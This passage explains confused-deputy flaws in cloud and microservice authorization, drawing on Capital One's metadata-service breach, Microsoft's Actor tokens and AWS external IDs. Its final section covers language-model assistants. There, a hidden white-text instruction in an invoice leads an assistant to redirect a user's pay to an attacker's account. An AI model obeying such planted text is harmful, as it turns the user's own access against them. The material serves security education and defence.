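A payroll service that requires the portal's bearer token would probably be safe from this version of the attack, since the code that downloads invoices doesn't need to attach it. The attacker needs an internal service that gives something valuable to any caller in the right network location, and every virtual machine on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had one.

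### The Capital One breach

A program on an AWS virtual machine needs credentials to use other AWS services, such as storage. Developers used to write these into the program or copy them onto the machine, where they could leak. AWS instead lets a customer assign a role, a set of permissions, to the machine. Programs on the machine get temporary credentials for that role from the instance metadata service, at the address 169.254.169.254. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that only software running on the machine can reach this address. The original version of the service made no other check, so a program could get the credentials with one ordinary web request.

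In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, used this service to copy data belonging to Capital One, an American bank. A federal jury convicted her in 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes commands to misconfigured servers that obtained credentials for their roles, and then the use of those credentials to list the customers' storage folders, or buckets. Krebs on Security gave more detail at the time, partly from a source with direct knowledge of the investigation:

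1. Capital One ran a web application firewall, a program that inspects requests to a website and passes on the acceptable ones. An error in its configuration let an outsider make it relay requests to other destinations.
2. Thompson had it relay a request to the metadata service. The request came from the firewall's own machine, so the metadata service answered with the credentials for that machine's role.
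3. The role had permission to list the files in any of the bank's buckets and to read them. With its credentials, Thompson could do the same.

Only the second step involves a confused deputy. Once Thompson had the credentials, she no longer needed the firewall, because anyone who had them could use them. The storage service then received properly authenticated requests from a role that had permission to read the files. It had no basis for refusing them and no information about who was using the role.

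BigDATAwire's *Capital One Hack Highlights Poor Data Security Practices* (2019), citing the criminal complaint, reports that Thompson accessed more than 700 buckets. The credit card applications in them included about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. *The Capital One Breach* (Daswani and Elbayadi, 2021) gives higher figures of 140,000 and 80,000, and counts more than 100 million applications. The *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019) covers 12 March to 17 July 2019. According to ProSight's *Lessons from the Capital One Data Breach*, Capital One learned of the theft on 17 July from a stranger who had seen Thompson's post about it on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

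Amazon denied that its metadata service or permission system had caused the breach in any way. In a statement to Krebs on Security, it blamed the misconfigured firewall and "not the underlying infrastructure". Evan Johnson, who managed a security team at Cloudflare, disagreed. He called SSRF a common and well-known problem, and argued that AWS had built no mitigation for it into its platform, although Google's cloud already required extra identifying information in requests to its own metadata service.

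Amazon was right that Capital One had configured the firewall and chosen the role's permissions. A firewall has no obvious need to read customers' credit card applications, and a narrower role would have made the stolen credentials nearly useless. But the metadata service also gave the role's credentials to an outsider because the request came from the right machine. A customer could misconfigure a firewall and give a role too many permissions without knowing that the service issued credentials based on where a request came from.

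### Version 2 of the metadata service

Before the end of 2019, AWS released a second version of the metadata service. AWS said in the announcement that the first version was "fully secure", but the new protections address almost exactly what had happened at Capital One. Under the new version, a program has to make two requests to get credentials. The first uses PUT, a type of web request that normally sends data to a server, and the metadata service replies with a secret session token that lasts up to six hours. The program then attaches the token to an ordinary request for the credentials.

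AWS designed each part of this exchange to defeat a particular kind of relay:

- Misconfigured web application firewalls rarely pass on PUT requests, so an outsider using one cannot get a token.
- Reverse proxies, which forward outside requests to internal servers, usually add a header (a labelled line at the top of a request) giving the original caller's address. The metadata service refuses to issue a token if that header is present.
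- In many SSRF flaws the attacker controls only the address that the server fetches. That is not enough to send a PUT request or to attach a token to the next one.
- The network message carrying the token has a limit of one hop. If the virtual machine is wrongly acting as a router, the message expires before it leaves.

Johnson had suggested following Google, which required a fixed header. AWS rejected this as too weak on its own, because it had found many SSRF flaws that let attackers set headers. AWS claims that the two-step exchange stops the "vast majority" of SSRF flaws. The exchange does not stop an attacker who controls the request's type, headers and address and can read the replies. An attacker who can run code on the machine can request a token like any other program there. The second version also leaves the role's permissions unchanged, so anyone who obtains the credentials can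 read as much as before.

Customers also have to turn the first version off. A machine that accepts both versions remains exposed even if all its own programs use the second, because an attacker can choose the first. Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, has published figures on how many of its customers' virtual machines accept only the second version. In September 2022 as many as 93% did not, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration Spotlight*. The share that did was 21% in 2023 and 32% in 2024, according to Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement*, and about half in 2025, according to Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*. About half of the AWS machines in this sample therefore still gave out credentials based on location alone six years after the breach. Older machines were less likely to accept only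 the second version. Microsoft's and Google's clouds enforce comparable protection by default, whereas AWS customers historically had to set it on each machine, according to an edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that malicious code hidden in software packages now looks for credentials in the metadata service. The second version of the service cannot prevent this, because the code runs on the machine itself. Stolen credentials work from anywhere, because cloud providers' interfaces are open to the internet by design.

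The usual countermeasure is a data perimeter, a rule that accepts valid credentials only when the request also comes from an expected network or account. This brings back network location as a check, but in addition to credentials rather than in place of them. Datadog found data perimeters at 55% of organizations, up from 40% in 2025. It counted every organization that had at least one policy with a relevant condition, so the figure does not measure how much of each organization's data the rules cover. Two kinds of policy can cover a whole organization, and only 2.3% used the more common one.

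### Zero trust

The general response to these failures is called zero trust. Bufalino and colleagues describe it as an approach that grants no implicit trust based on physical location, network location, or device ownership. Every connection therefore needs strong authentication and authorization, even between two programs in the same data centre.

Google published an influential example, BeyondCorp, in 2014. Google put its internal applications on the internet behind a proxy that granted access based on the employee's identity and the state of their device, so an employee in a Google office had no more access than one in a café. BeyondCorp dealt mainly with requests from people to applications. The requests that an application then makes to other services are a separate problem, and the payroll records leak through those requests.

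The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined zero trust in general terms in Special Publication 800-207 (2020). In that model, an organization grants access to individual resources, one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs. A supplement, 800-207A (2023), applies the model to applications made of many services. It calls for encryption between services, authentication of the calling service, a check that this service may call the other, authentication of the end user, and a check, missing from the payroll service, that the user may access the resource.

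US government policy has also moved toward zero trust. In January 2022 the White House's budget office directed federal agencies to meet a set of zero trust goals by the end of the 2024 fiscal year, including encrypting web traffic inside their own networks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes a maturity model that agencies can use to measure their progress, and revised it in 2023. All this guidance treats authorization as part of zero trust, so an organization that only encrypts its internal traffic and gives every program a certificate has adopted just the part that concerns authentication.

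### What a certificate proves

That part usually uses mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption that websites use, and normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the caller also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. SPIFFE, an open standard, defines how to name programs in these certificates. The portal's name might be `spiffe://company.example/expenses-portal`. The company's identity system checks facts about the running program, such as its machine and service account, before issuing a certificate. The certificate typically expires within hours or days.

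Engineers usually add this by installing a service mesh, software that typically places a small proxy beside every program. The proxies encrypt the traffic and exchange certificates, so the programs do not need to change.

This would improve the payroll company's security. An intruder on an office laptop could not pass as the portal, even by forging its address, and anybody recording the internal network would get only encrypted data. The private key also never crosses the network, so it is harder to steal than a bearer token.

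Suppose the company completes this work, and every internal connection uses mutual TLS. Ana signs in and changes the record number in her browser's request from 217 to 218. The portal has the bug described earlier, so it passes the number on. Its proxy presents a valid certificate, the payroll service confirms that the caller is the portal, and it returns Ben's record over an encrypted connection. Ana can do this with any of the 399 records that are not hers.

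| What the payroll service checks | Ana requests her own record | Ana requests Ben's record |
|---|---|---|
| The request comes from an internal address | allowed | allowed |
| The caller has the portal's certificate | allowed | allowed |
| The portal may read payroll records | allowed | allowed |
| Ana may read this record | allowed | refused |

The payroll service cannot make the last check from the certificate alone, although tokens that carry a user's identity can supply the missing information.

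Mutual TLS may even help a forged request. In a mesh, the proxy automatically presents the portal's certificate for whatever the portal sends, including a download that an attacker has directed at `payroll.internal`, so the certificate becomes another form of ambient authority. A bearer token that only the payroll code attaches would be missing from that request.

### Rules between services

Mutual TLS also does not control which services may call which. *Automatic Policy Generation for Inter-Service Access Control of Microservices* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical application in which doctors use a diagnosis service that fetches records from a patients service. A separate logging service has no need for patient data, but an attacker who takes it over can use its valid certificate to request patient records directly.

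A service mesh can prevent this with a rule naming the permitted callers. In the example from Xing Li and colleagues, the rule allows the diagnosis service to make read requests to `/patients/*` and gives the logging service no access. But the asterisk matches every patient. The rule does not specify the doctor or that doctor's patients, so the diagnosis service can fetch any patient's record for any doctor.

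Kubernetes's own network policies work with network addresses and ports, and *Meshlib* (2026) notes that rules at that level cannot distinguish between operations that share a connection. For example, a login service may need to look up a user by name in the user management service, but a rule that only opens the port would also let it call every other operation of that service. A more detailed rule can limit the login service to the one path it needs.

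Administrators often do not write even the coarse rules. Xing Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to scale. Twitter had roughly a thousand microservices in 2016. A thousand services can form 999,000 pairs of caller and recipient, and each new release may change which pairs are legitimate. The researchers' tool, AutoArmor, therefore analyzes each service's source code to find the requests it can make, then generates rules that permit only those. *Towards Automated Inter-Service Authorization for Microservice Applications* (Li, Chen and Lin, 2019) describes an earlier prototype that found all 96 requests the researchers had identified by hand in three demonstration applications.

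AutoArmor's scope excludes attacks by end users. The tool would stop the logging service from reading patient records, because the logging service's code contains no request for them. It would permit the portal's request for Ben's record, because the portal's code is supposed to request payroll records.

### How often the rules are missing

The AutoArmor work does not measure how many organizations lack such rules. The closest measurement comes from Bufalino and colleagues, who examined 287 open-source applications packaged for Kubernetes and found that 241 of the packages (84%) contained no network policies or left them switched off.

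The results varied with who made the package. Policies were missing or turned off in 156 of the 158 applications from Bitnami, which publishes packages for others to reuse. Among organizations that maintain packages for their own software, the same was true of only two of Wikimedia's 27 applications and none of the European Environment Agency's 19. Publishers of shared packages told the researchers that policies were too specific to each user to include, and that users should write their own. Some users surely do, so the 84% figure, which covers packages as published, may overstate how many applications run without policies. The applications are also not a random sample of the software companies use.

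The researchers switched on the network policies in the 101 applications that included them, and in 18 of these they could still reach ports that the configuration had described wrongly or left out. They also warn that a service mesh does not remove the need for network policies, since Kubernetes by default lets programs connect to each other directly, bypassing the mesh.

Missing rules matter most when an attacker already controls one internal program, and known vulnerabilities that could give an attacker that control have become more common. Datadog found that the median cloud service had 4 serious known vulnerabilities in February 2026 and 16 in November, and it attributes the increase to AI models that are good at finding them.

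### When every rule is satisfied

Even rules that cover every connection between services can permit an attack. *eMicro* (Putra, Bajaber and colleagues, 2026) describes a photo-sharing application whose public web server passes visitors' requests to an image service and occasionally fetches short-lived tokens from a credentials service for its own use. The rules must therefore allow the web server to call the credentials service. If the web server has an SSRF flaw, a visitor can make it send that call, using the same method as the Capital One attack. The rules allow the call because they depend only on which two programs are communicating.

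eMicro attaches a compact label to each request that records which services led to it. An administrator can then allow the web server to call the credentials service when it starts the request itself, but not when it is responding to a visitor. In tests, the system blocked all the malicious requests and added less than 10 microseconds to each request.

This separates two purposes of the same program, much as Tymshare's switching of hats did, but without relying on the program to choose correctly. It would protect the payroll service from monthly pay run requests that began in an employee's browser, but it would not protect Ben's record from Ana, because requests for her record and his both go from the browser to the portal to the payroll service.

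Researchers regularly find flaws of that last kind when they look for them. *Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that combines a language model with conventional code analysis. When run on 21 open-source microservice applications, the tool reported 30 cases in which a user could exceed their permissions. The researchers confirmed 22 of these by hand, all previously unknown. The confirmed cases cover several kinds of fault, and some of the applications are demonstrations, so the count does not show how common such flaws are in commercial software.

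One of the 22 was in Mall4cloud, a shopping application. In the researchers' simplified version of the code, the first service checks that the user has signed in and forwards a request to change the user's role. The second service authenticates the user again and checks that the user may change roles. Neither checks which role the user has asked for, so a user can ask to become an administrator.

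In another shopping application, Newbee Mall, Penghui Li and colleagues found that any signed-in user could mark any order as paid by supplying its number. The code checked that the order was awaiting payment, but not that it belonged to the user. The function for cancelling orders in the same file did check the owner.

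## Trusted services that act for others

The payroll service could refuse Ana's request for Ben's record if it knew that the request came from Ana. The simplest way to arrange this is for the portal to add her employee number to every request, often in a header:

`GET /records/217`
`X-Employee: 1042`

The payroll service now confirms from the certificate that the caller is the portal, then checks whether employee 1042 may read record 217. If Ana changes the record number in her browser to 218, the portal sends 218 along with 1042, the employee number it took from her login, and the payroll service refuses the request. The portal's old bug no longer exposes the other 399 records.

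But the payroll service accepts the employee number only because the portal sent it. If the portal's developers take the number from a form field instead of the login, Ana can type in Ben's. If the portal copies headers from the browser's request into its own, she can add the employee number header herself. Anyone who steals the portal's credential can send the number of any of the 400 employees. The user names that `rlogin` sent had the same weakness.

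Microsoft has spent years of engineering time removing arrangements like this from its own products. *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (Kannan, 2025) defines high-privileged access as broad access to customers' content that lets a service impersonate users "without providing any proof of user context". In the post's example, application A stores customers' content and application B can fetch it without identifying a user. Anyone who compromises B or obtains its token can act as any user of A.

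Microsoft reviewed how its Microsoft 365 applications call one another, withdrew older authentication protocols that allowed this kind of access, and redesigned some of the applications that depended on it. It also narrowed permissions, so that an application that reads a few SharePoint sites can access only those sites. According to Kannan, more than 200 engineers worked on this and had dealt with more than 1,000 cases by July 2025. The post does not give the number of remaining cases, so it is hard to judge what share of the total that was.

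### Microsoft's Actor tokens

Six days after that post appeared, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema reported a flaw that let him act as any user in almost any organization that used Entra ID, the Microsoft service that signs people in to Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud. Entra ID keeps each organization's users, groups and settings in a separate directory, called a tenant. The flaw involved Actor tokens, which are undocumented tokens that Microsoft's services use to call one another on behalf of users.

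Suppose Ana uses Exchange, Microsoft's email service, to create a group, and Exchange has to record the group in her company's tenant. As Mollema, in *One Token to rule them all*, explains, Exchange sends one token inside another:

- The inner one is the Actor token. It identifies Exchange as the caller, names the tenant and the service that will receive the request, and marks Exchange as trusted to act for users. Entra ID signs it, so the receiving service can detect any change.
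- The outer one names the user. Exchange writes it without contacting Entra ID, and nobody signs it.

The receiving service can verify that Entra ID issued the Actor token to Exchange for this tenant, but it takes the user's identity from the unsigned outer token, just as the payroll service takes the employee number from a header. Exchange can put the same Actor token inside any number of outer tokens, so anyone who holds it can call the service it covers as any user in the tenant, including administrators.

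An Actor token lasts for 24 hours, and nobody can revoke it before then. It bypasses Conditional Access, the rules an organization uses to restrict sign-ins. Entra ID did not log when it issued an Actor token, and it could not log the creation of the outer token because it was not involved. Only the receiving service could record what happened. Azure AD Graph, one of these services and an older interface for reading and changing a tenant's directory, did not log reads.

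Changes to the directory usually did appear in the tenant's audit log. The entry paired the impersonated administrator's account name with the display name of the Microsoft service, such as "Office 365 Exchange Online". Mollema used this mismatch to write a search for possible abuse. Somebody who didn't know about the mismatch would have taken the change for the administrator's routine work.

### The missing tenant comparison

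Those properties were part of Microsoft's design. The vulnerability was a separate mistake in Azure AD Graph, which did not check that the Actor token and the outer token named the same tenant.

Mollema had a valid Actor token for a test tenant, because a tenant's administrators could hold a credential for Exchange there. He put a different tenant in the outer token and expected Azure AD Graph to reject the request. It replied that the user did not exist in that tenant, which meant it had accepted the token and looked for the user. When he named a user who did exist, it returned the data he requested.

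The identifiers Mollema needed were not secret. A tenant's identifier is public, and Azure AD Graph identified users by an internal number that Microsoft had assigned in increasing order, so an attacker could guess it. An organization could also look up the number of anyone it had invited as a guest and use it in that person's home tenant. Mollema estimated that an attacker who followed guest accounts from one organization to the next could, within minutes, have collected the information needed to compromise most tenants. He tested the individual steps only in his own tenants and could not test the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments.

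Either fault would have done much less harm without the other. If Azure AD Graph had compared the tenants, a stolen Actor token would still have let an attacker act as any user, but only in the tenant it came from. If Entra ID had signed the statement naming the user, as it would with a standard delegation token, nobody could have changed the tenant in that statement, and the missing comparison would have been close to harmless. Mollema similarly calls the validation failure "a bad oversight", but attributes the size of the impact, and the lack of traces, to a design that in his opinion should never have existed.

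Microsoft's official advisory, *MSRC_CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and classifies it as improper authentication. That classification is fair with respect to the user, but the Actor token was genuine, and Azure AD Graph correctly identified the application it belonged to.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had a fix running worldwide on 17 July. On 6 August, Microsoft also stopped customers from using credentials like his to obtain Actor tokens for Azure AD Graph, which essentially confined those tokens to Microsoft's internal services. Mollema published his account on 17 September. The next day, Microsoft changed its rating of the attack's complexity from high to low.

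Microsoft detected no abuse in its internal telemetry, and SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise* reports that Mollema found no evidence of it either. Customers have little way to check, because reading a directory through Azure AD Graph left nothing in their logs. The July fix left the design in place, so Microsoft's services can still use Actor tokens. Mollema criticizes the company for not disclosing how many do.

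### One provider and many customers

Companies often give outside providers access to their cloud accounts, for example to monitor security or costs. The deputy then belongs to another organization and works for many customers at once. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains the risk through Example Corp, a fictional company that monitors spending.

Each customer creates a role in its own AWS account, with permission to read the data that Example Corp needs. The role has a trust policy, which lists who may use it, and the customer puts Example Corp's AWS account on the list. Example Corp can then request temporary credentials for the role, a step called assuming the role. To do so it needs the role's full name, which contains the customer's account number:

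`arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/ExampleRole`

Suppose the payroll company signs up and enters this name on Example Corp's website. A rival also signs up, but enters the payroll company's role name instead of its own. Example Corp asks AWS for credentials for that role. AWS correctly confirms that the request comes from Example Corp and that the trust policy allows Example Corp, so it issues the credentials. Example Corp then shows the rival what the payroll company spends.

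The rival only has to learn or guess the name. According to Praetorian's *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors*, account numbers and role names leak through documentation, code repositories, screenshots and slides. Some names are easy to guess because a provider may tell every customer to use the same short role name. Tools can also try likely names against a known account number, and the failed attempts appear in the attacker's logs, not the victim's.

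AWS's remedy is the external ID, a value that Example Corp includes whenever it assumes a role. Suppose Example Corp assigns 12345 to the payroll company and 67890 to the rival. Each company adds a condition to its trust policy requiring its own external ID.

| Customer using Example Corp's website | Role that the customer names | External ID that Example Corp sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll company | Payroll company's | 12345 | allowed |
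| Rival | Rival's own | 67890 | allowed |
| Rival | Payroll company's | 67890 | refused |

Without the condition, AWS would allow all three. The external ID in effect adds a row for "Example Corp, acting for the payroll company" to the access matrix.

### Who chooses the external ID

The check works only if Example Corp assigns the ID and attaches it based on which customer has signed in. If customers could enter the ID themselves, the rival could enter the payroll company's ID, 12345, along with its role name, and AWS would allow the request.

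If the provider controls the ID, it does not have to be secret. The rival may find out that the payroll company's number is 12345, but has no way to make Example Corp send it. AWS takes this view, and so does Datadog Security Labs' *A SaaS provider's guide to securely integrating with customers' AWS accounts* (2024). Praetorian still recommends guarding the ID like a private key, because an attacker who finds another flaw in the provider's website, such as server-side request forgery, could use a role's name and external ID to assume that role directly. Secrecy is a sensible extra protection against such an attacker, but it doesn't make it safe to let customers choose the ID.

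The customer must also add the condition to the trust policy, or the external ID has no effect. The Datadog Security Labs guide recommends that a provider first try to assume a new customer's role without an external ID. If AWS allows it, the role is unprotected and the provider should refuse to use it. The guide suggests repeating the test on a schedule, because a customer may later edit the policy.

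An external ID distinguishes between customers, but not between users within one customer. If Ana may see only her own department's spending, Example Corp has to enforce that in its own software. Evans points out in *Cloud Vendor Integrations Gone Wrong* that the external ID check also becomes meaningless if an attacker takes over the customer's login at the provider, or the provider's whole platform. A trust policy that names Example Corp's account trusts any program in that account that Example Corp has given the necessary permission. The customer can instead name a single Example Corp role, but then Example Corp can't rename that role, or delete and recreate it, without breaking its customers' connections.

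Evans and a colleague, Eric Johnson, found a fault of this kind in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, which scans customers' cloud accounts, including those on AWS, for insecure settings. SANS, the security training organization, reports that under certain conditions the fault could expose one customer's security findings to unauthorized third parties. Evans and Johnson reported it on 7 February 2024, and Microsoft rated it critical a month later. A provider that runs outside AWS may sign in with a token from its own identity system, and AWS's operation for such tokens does not accept an external ID. The trust policy then has to check some other value that differs by customer, such as the session name. In Evans's demonstration, the provider names each session after whoever has signed in, so a customer called Alice protects her role by accepting only sessions named `cdim_alice`.

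On Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to Praetorian, the customer instead gives the provider a credential for the customer's own account. The rival cannot submit a credential for the payroll company's account because it does not have one. Like a capability, the credential both identifies the account and grants access to it. However, the provider has to store a secret for every customer. The Datadog Security Labs guide advises against AWS's version of this because leaked long-lived keys are the most common cause of security incidents on AWS. Praetorian agrees that roles can be secure but disputes that they are always the better choice, because it had found many providers making mistakes with them.

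### Source conditions

AWS's own services also act for many customers. CloudTrail, which records activity in an AWS account, writes its logs to a storage bucket that may be in a different account. The bucket's owner permits this by adding CloudTrail to the bucket's policy. But CloudTrail calls the storage service under the same name whichever customer it is working for, so a stranger who knows the bucket's name can set up CloudTrail in their own account to write there, and the storage service will accept the logs. AWS says the policy authorizes the service and "not the actor who configured the calling service".

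To close this gap, AWS's services include in their requests information about whom they are acting for, and the bucket's policy can set conditions on it. `aws:SourceAccount` restricts access to requests on behalf of a particular account, and `aws:SourceArn` to requests on behalf of a particular resource, such as one CloudTrail log. `aws:SourceOrgID` covers all the accounts of an organization. These conditions serve the same purpose as an external ID, but nobody has to assign or store a number. AWS supplies the values, so the stranger cannot choose them.

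The bucket's owner still has to write the condition. An organization can apply one to all its accounts at once through a resource control policy. In 2026 Datadog found that only 0.4% of organizations used such policies to restrict where requests may come from, while 47% used the policies of individual buckets. Both figures also count restrictions on networks and on callers' accounts, so the shares that check whom an AWS service is acting for can be no higher.

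### The AppSync flaw

When a customer's policy has no source condition, the AWS service has to make sure it is acting for the right customer. AppSync, for example, is used to build interfaces to data stored elsewhere in AWS. A developer creates a role that can reach the data, writes a trust policy that lets AppSync assume the role, and gives AppSync the role's name. The trust policy shown in Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) contains no further condition, so AppSync can assume the role no matter which customer it is acting for.

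AppSync itself therefore checked that the account number in the role's name matched the developer's account, and returned an error if it didn't. The check looked for the role's name in a field called `serviceRoleArn`, but AppSync accepted field names in any mixture of upper and lower case. If the request spelled the field `servicerolearn`, the check did not find it, but AppSync still used the role.

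An AWS customer could therefore attach another customer's role to an AppSync interface and use whatever the role had access to. The researchers give the example of a fictional events company whose role can read and change its table of private meetings. An outsider who learned the role's name could have copied the whole table. The attack worked on any role that trusted AppSync, in any account. The only barrier between customers was a case-sensitive comparison.

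Datadog Security Labs reported the flaw on 1 September 2022, and AWS fixed it on 6 September. AWS (2022) called it a "case-sensitivity parsing issue". AWS examined logs back to the service's launch and concluded that the only accounts involved belonged to the researcher. This is firmer evidence than Microsoft had about Actor tokens, because AWS could search the complete period. Customers could not easily have reached the same conclusion from their own logs, which showed AppSync assuming a role that it assumed every day.

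A source condition in the role's trust policy might have provided a second check, although AWS tells customers to look up which conditions each service supports. Datadog Security Labs' *Amplified exposure* (2024) describes a later problem, similar to AppSync's, in which outsiders could take over roles associated with Amplify, another AWS service. AWS released one patch in February 2024, and a second in April to stop attackers from assuming the affected roles from other accounts.

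### How often providers get external IDs wrong

The main evidence on providers is a survey Praetorian published in June 2020. It covered 90 vendors whose products connect to customers' AWS accounts through roles, and excluded vendors that accept only keys. The websites of 37% handled the external ID incorrectly. Some had no external ID or recommended the same one to everybody, while others let the customer choose it or protected it on the sign-up form but not on the form for later changes. At another 15%, the website displayed the ID as fixed, but the server accepted a different value when the tester altered the request. Together, the two groups make up about 47 of the 90 vendors.

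When testers could change an ID, they opened a second account with the vendor to see whether anything else would stop the attack. Many vendors did stop it, by refusing to connect an AWS account that another customer had already connected. Praetorian considered this an unreliable substitute, because a customer who ends a trial may remove the account from the vendor's website and forget to delete the role. Somebody else can then connect the account, and the role still trusts the vendor.

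Some vendors made the ID editable because a large customer may have 50 or more AWS accounts, and using one ID for all of them is convenient. The consequences depended on the vendor's permissions. A product that reads only billing information would reveal little, but some vendors had permission to change their customers' systems, in certain cases as administrators.

The 90 vendors were not a random sample, so the survey does not give a rate for the whole industry. The result is still poor for companies that should have known better, since most of them sold cloud security and many had been paying for penetration tests for years.

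A newer figure looks much better but measures something else. In 2024 Datadog found that 2% of the roles its customers had created for known vendors did not require an external ID. Organizations had an average of 10.2 vendor roles each, with a median of 3, so 2% of the average is roughly one unprotected role for every five organizations. Datadog also found that 10% of these integrations were dangerously overprivileged, meaning that the vendor could take over the account or read all its data.

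Datadog's 2% covers customers who left the external ID condition out of the trust policy, whereas Praetorian's 52% covers vendors who let an attacker choose the ID. A role that requires the external ID 12345 can still be open to attack if the vendor sends 12345 for anyone who types it in. Vendors may well have improved since 2020, particularly as Praetorian tried to contact all those it had found vulnerable, but the Datadog figure is not evidence of that. Datadog's 2026 study has no figure for external IDs.

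### Names that anyone can supply

In all these cases, the receiving system correctly identified the calling service. The request also contained an employee number or the name of a user in a tenant, a role or a bucket. The requester could supply that identifier without having any right to what it referred to, as the Tymshare customer did with the billing file, and nothing in the request connected the requester to the thing identified. A flaw in ServiceNow's AI assistant followed the same pattern.

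External IDs and source conditions record whom the deputy is acting for. Their protection depends on how precisely they identify that party. For example, GitHub runs automated jobs for software projects, and a job can sign in to AWS with a GitHub-issued token that identifies the job's project. Datadog Security Labs' *Exploring GitHub to AWS keyless authentication flaws* reports finding roles whose trust policies did not specify the project. A job from any GitHub project could assume these roles, including a project that an attacker had created for the purpose.

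Even a policy that specifies the project may identify it by a name that someone else can later take over. A talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec (2026) described how someone can register a project path after its owner deletes it and so gain the access of any cloud role that still trusts the path. The speakers analysed thousands of AWS and Azure environments and reported that a large percentage of the owners of such paths were vulnerable, each putting an average of 10 to 12 cloud identities at risk. The attacker's token is genuine, and the name in it matches the policy even though the name has a new owner.

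## A language model as the internal caller

Suppose the payroll company replaces the expenses portal with an assistant. Employees ask for things in ordinary language, and a language model decides which internal services to call. The payroll service does not have to change. It still answers requests from one trusted program with permission to read all 400 records. But the portal's developers wrote the code that chose the record number, so they could make sure it came from Ana's login. In the assistant, the model chooses the record number based on whatever text it has read.

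### The path of a tool call

A language model produces only text, so it needs ordinary software to carry out its requests. The assistant's developers supply a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that the software executes. If Ana asks what she earned in October, her question leads to these steps:

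1. Ana signs in. The application, meaning the ordinary program around the model, learns from her login that she is employee 1042.
2. The application combines the developers' instructions, the list of tools and Ana's question into one text and sends it to the model. Her identity can drop out here, because the application may not include it. If it does, her employee number is only more text, which something later in the conversation may contradict.
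3. The model writes a tool call, such as `{"tool": "get_pay_record", "arguments": {"record": 217}}`. The call names a record but has no field for the person asking.
4. A part of the application called the dispatcher finds the function named `get_pay_record`, checks that 217 is a number and runs the function. Ana's session is still in the application's memory, but the dispatcher may pass on only the model's arguments.
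5. The function attaches a stored credential, often a bearer token for the assistant's service account. It is the same token for every employee.
6. The payroll service checks the token, finds that the assistant may read record 217 and returns it. The application adds the record to the model's text, and the model writes an answer or another tool call.

The request to the payroll service identifies the assistant rather than Ana, just as the portal's requests identified the portal. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that a service receiving a static key of this kind cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised program or a manipulated call. (An agent is a model that works through a task by making a series of tool calls.) They also note that the parties to a request are now separate. In the portal, one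 program chose the record and held the token. In the assistant, the model chooses the record but has no credential of its own, and the application holds the token without taking part in the choice.

More context is lost when one agent hands work to another. An assistant may ask a second model to collect pay figures, giving it a one-line summary of what Ana wanted. If the second model's tools use their own service account, the payroll service receives a request from a program Ana has never heard of, based on the assistant's summary of her request. Surapani and colleagues call the resulting action authenticated but "semantically detached from the original authorization".

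The application has Ana's identity from the moment she signs in, and at step 4 the same program holds both her identity and the tool call. The developers could compare the two there, or pass her identity to the payroll service.

### The Model Context Protocol

Developers once had to write separate code to connect each assistant to each service. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called an MCP server describes its tools in a common format, and any assistant that supports the protocol can list and call them. The payroll team could publish one server that every assistant in the company could use. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public MCP repositories that counted 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and found that a growing share take actions instead of only reading data.

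An MCP server adds another deputy to the path. The assistant calls the server, the server calls the payroll service, and the stored credential may now belong to the server. MCP has its own authorization rules, but the format of a tool call specifies only what the assistant is requesting, so a valid call for record 218 doesn't show that Ana is allowed to read it.

The protocol also makes it easy for an assistant's access to grow. According to Surapani and colleagues, an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain tools for email or payments, or a server may change its tools' descriptions, without any change to the assistant's code. They recommend a new approval whenever this happens. They also cite work by Bühler and colleagues showing that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to their host machines.

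### Confused deputy and prompt injection

Suppose Ana asks the assistant for Ben's October payslip, which she has no right to see. The model writes a call for record 218, and the function attaches the assistant's token. The payroll service returns the record because the assistant's token has access to it.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define this failure using a set of permissions *R*, in which the pair (*a*, *b*) means that *a* may access *b*. A confused deputy occurs when an agent's action accesses a resource and

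(user, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

In an example from Siu and colleagues, an employee with no access to the HR database asks an agent for all employees' salaries, and the agent fetches them with its own permissions. In the access matrix, the cell for the database is empty in the employee's row and filled in the agent's, much as with the compiler at Tymshare. Siu and colleagues classify the failure as a breach of "source authorization". But their formal definition tests only whether an instruction came from an authenticated source. The employee was authenticated, so the request passes that test, and the comparison with *R* detects the problem.

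Suppose Ana gives the assistant a hotel invoice and asks it to file an expense claim. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the invoice, in white type on a white background, to change the bank account that receives Ana's travel money. The model writes a call to the tool for updating bank details, with the attacker's account number as the argument. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. Engineers call it indirect when the text comes from an outside source such as an email or a web page.

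Siu and colleagues define an indirect prompt injection by two conditions, both of which must hold for the action in question:

- at least one of the inputs that the agent followed as instructions came from a source that the system had not authenticated;
- the action does not serve the task that the user set.

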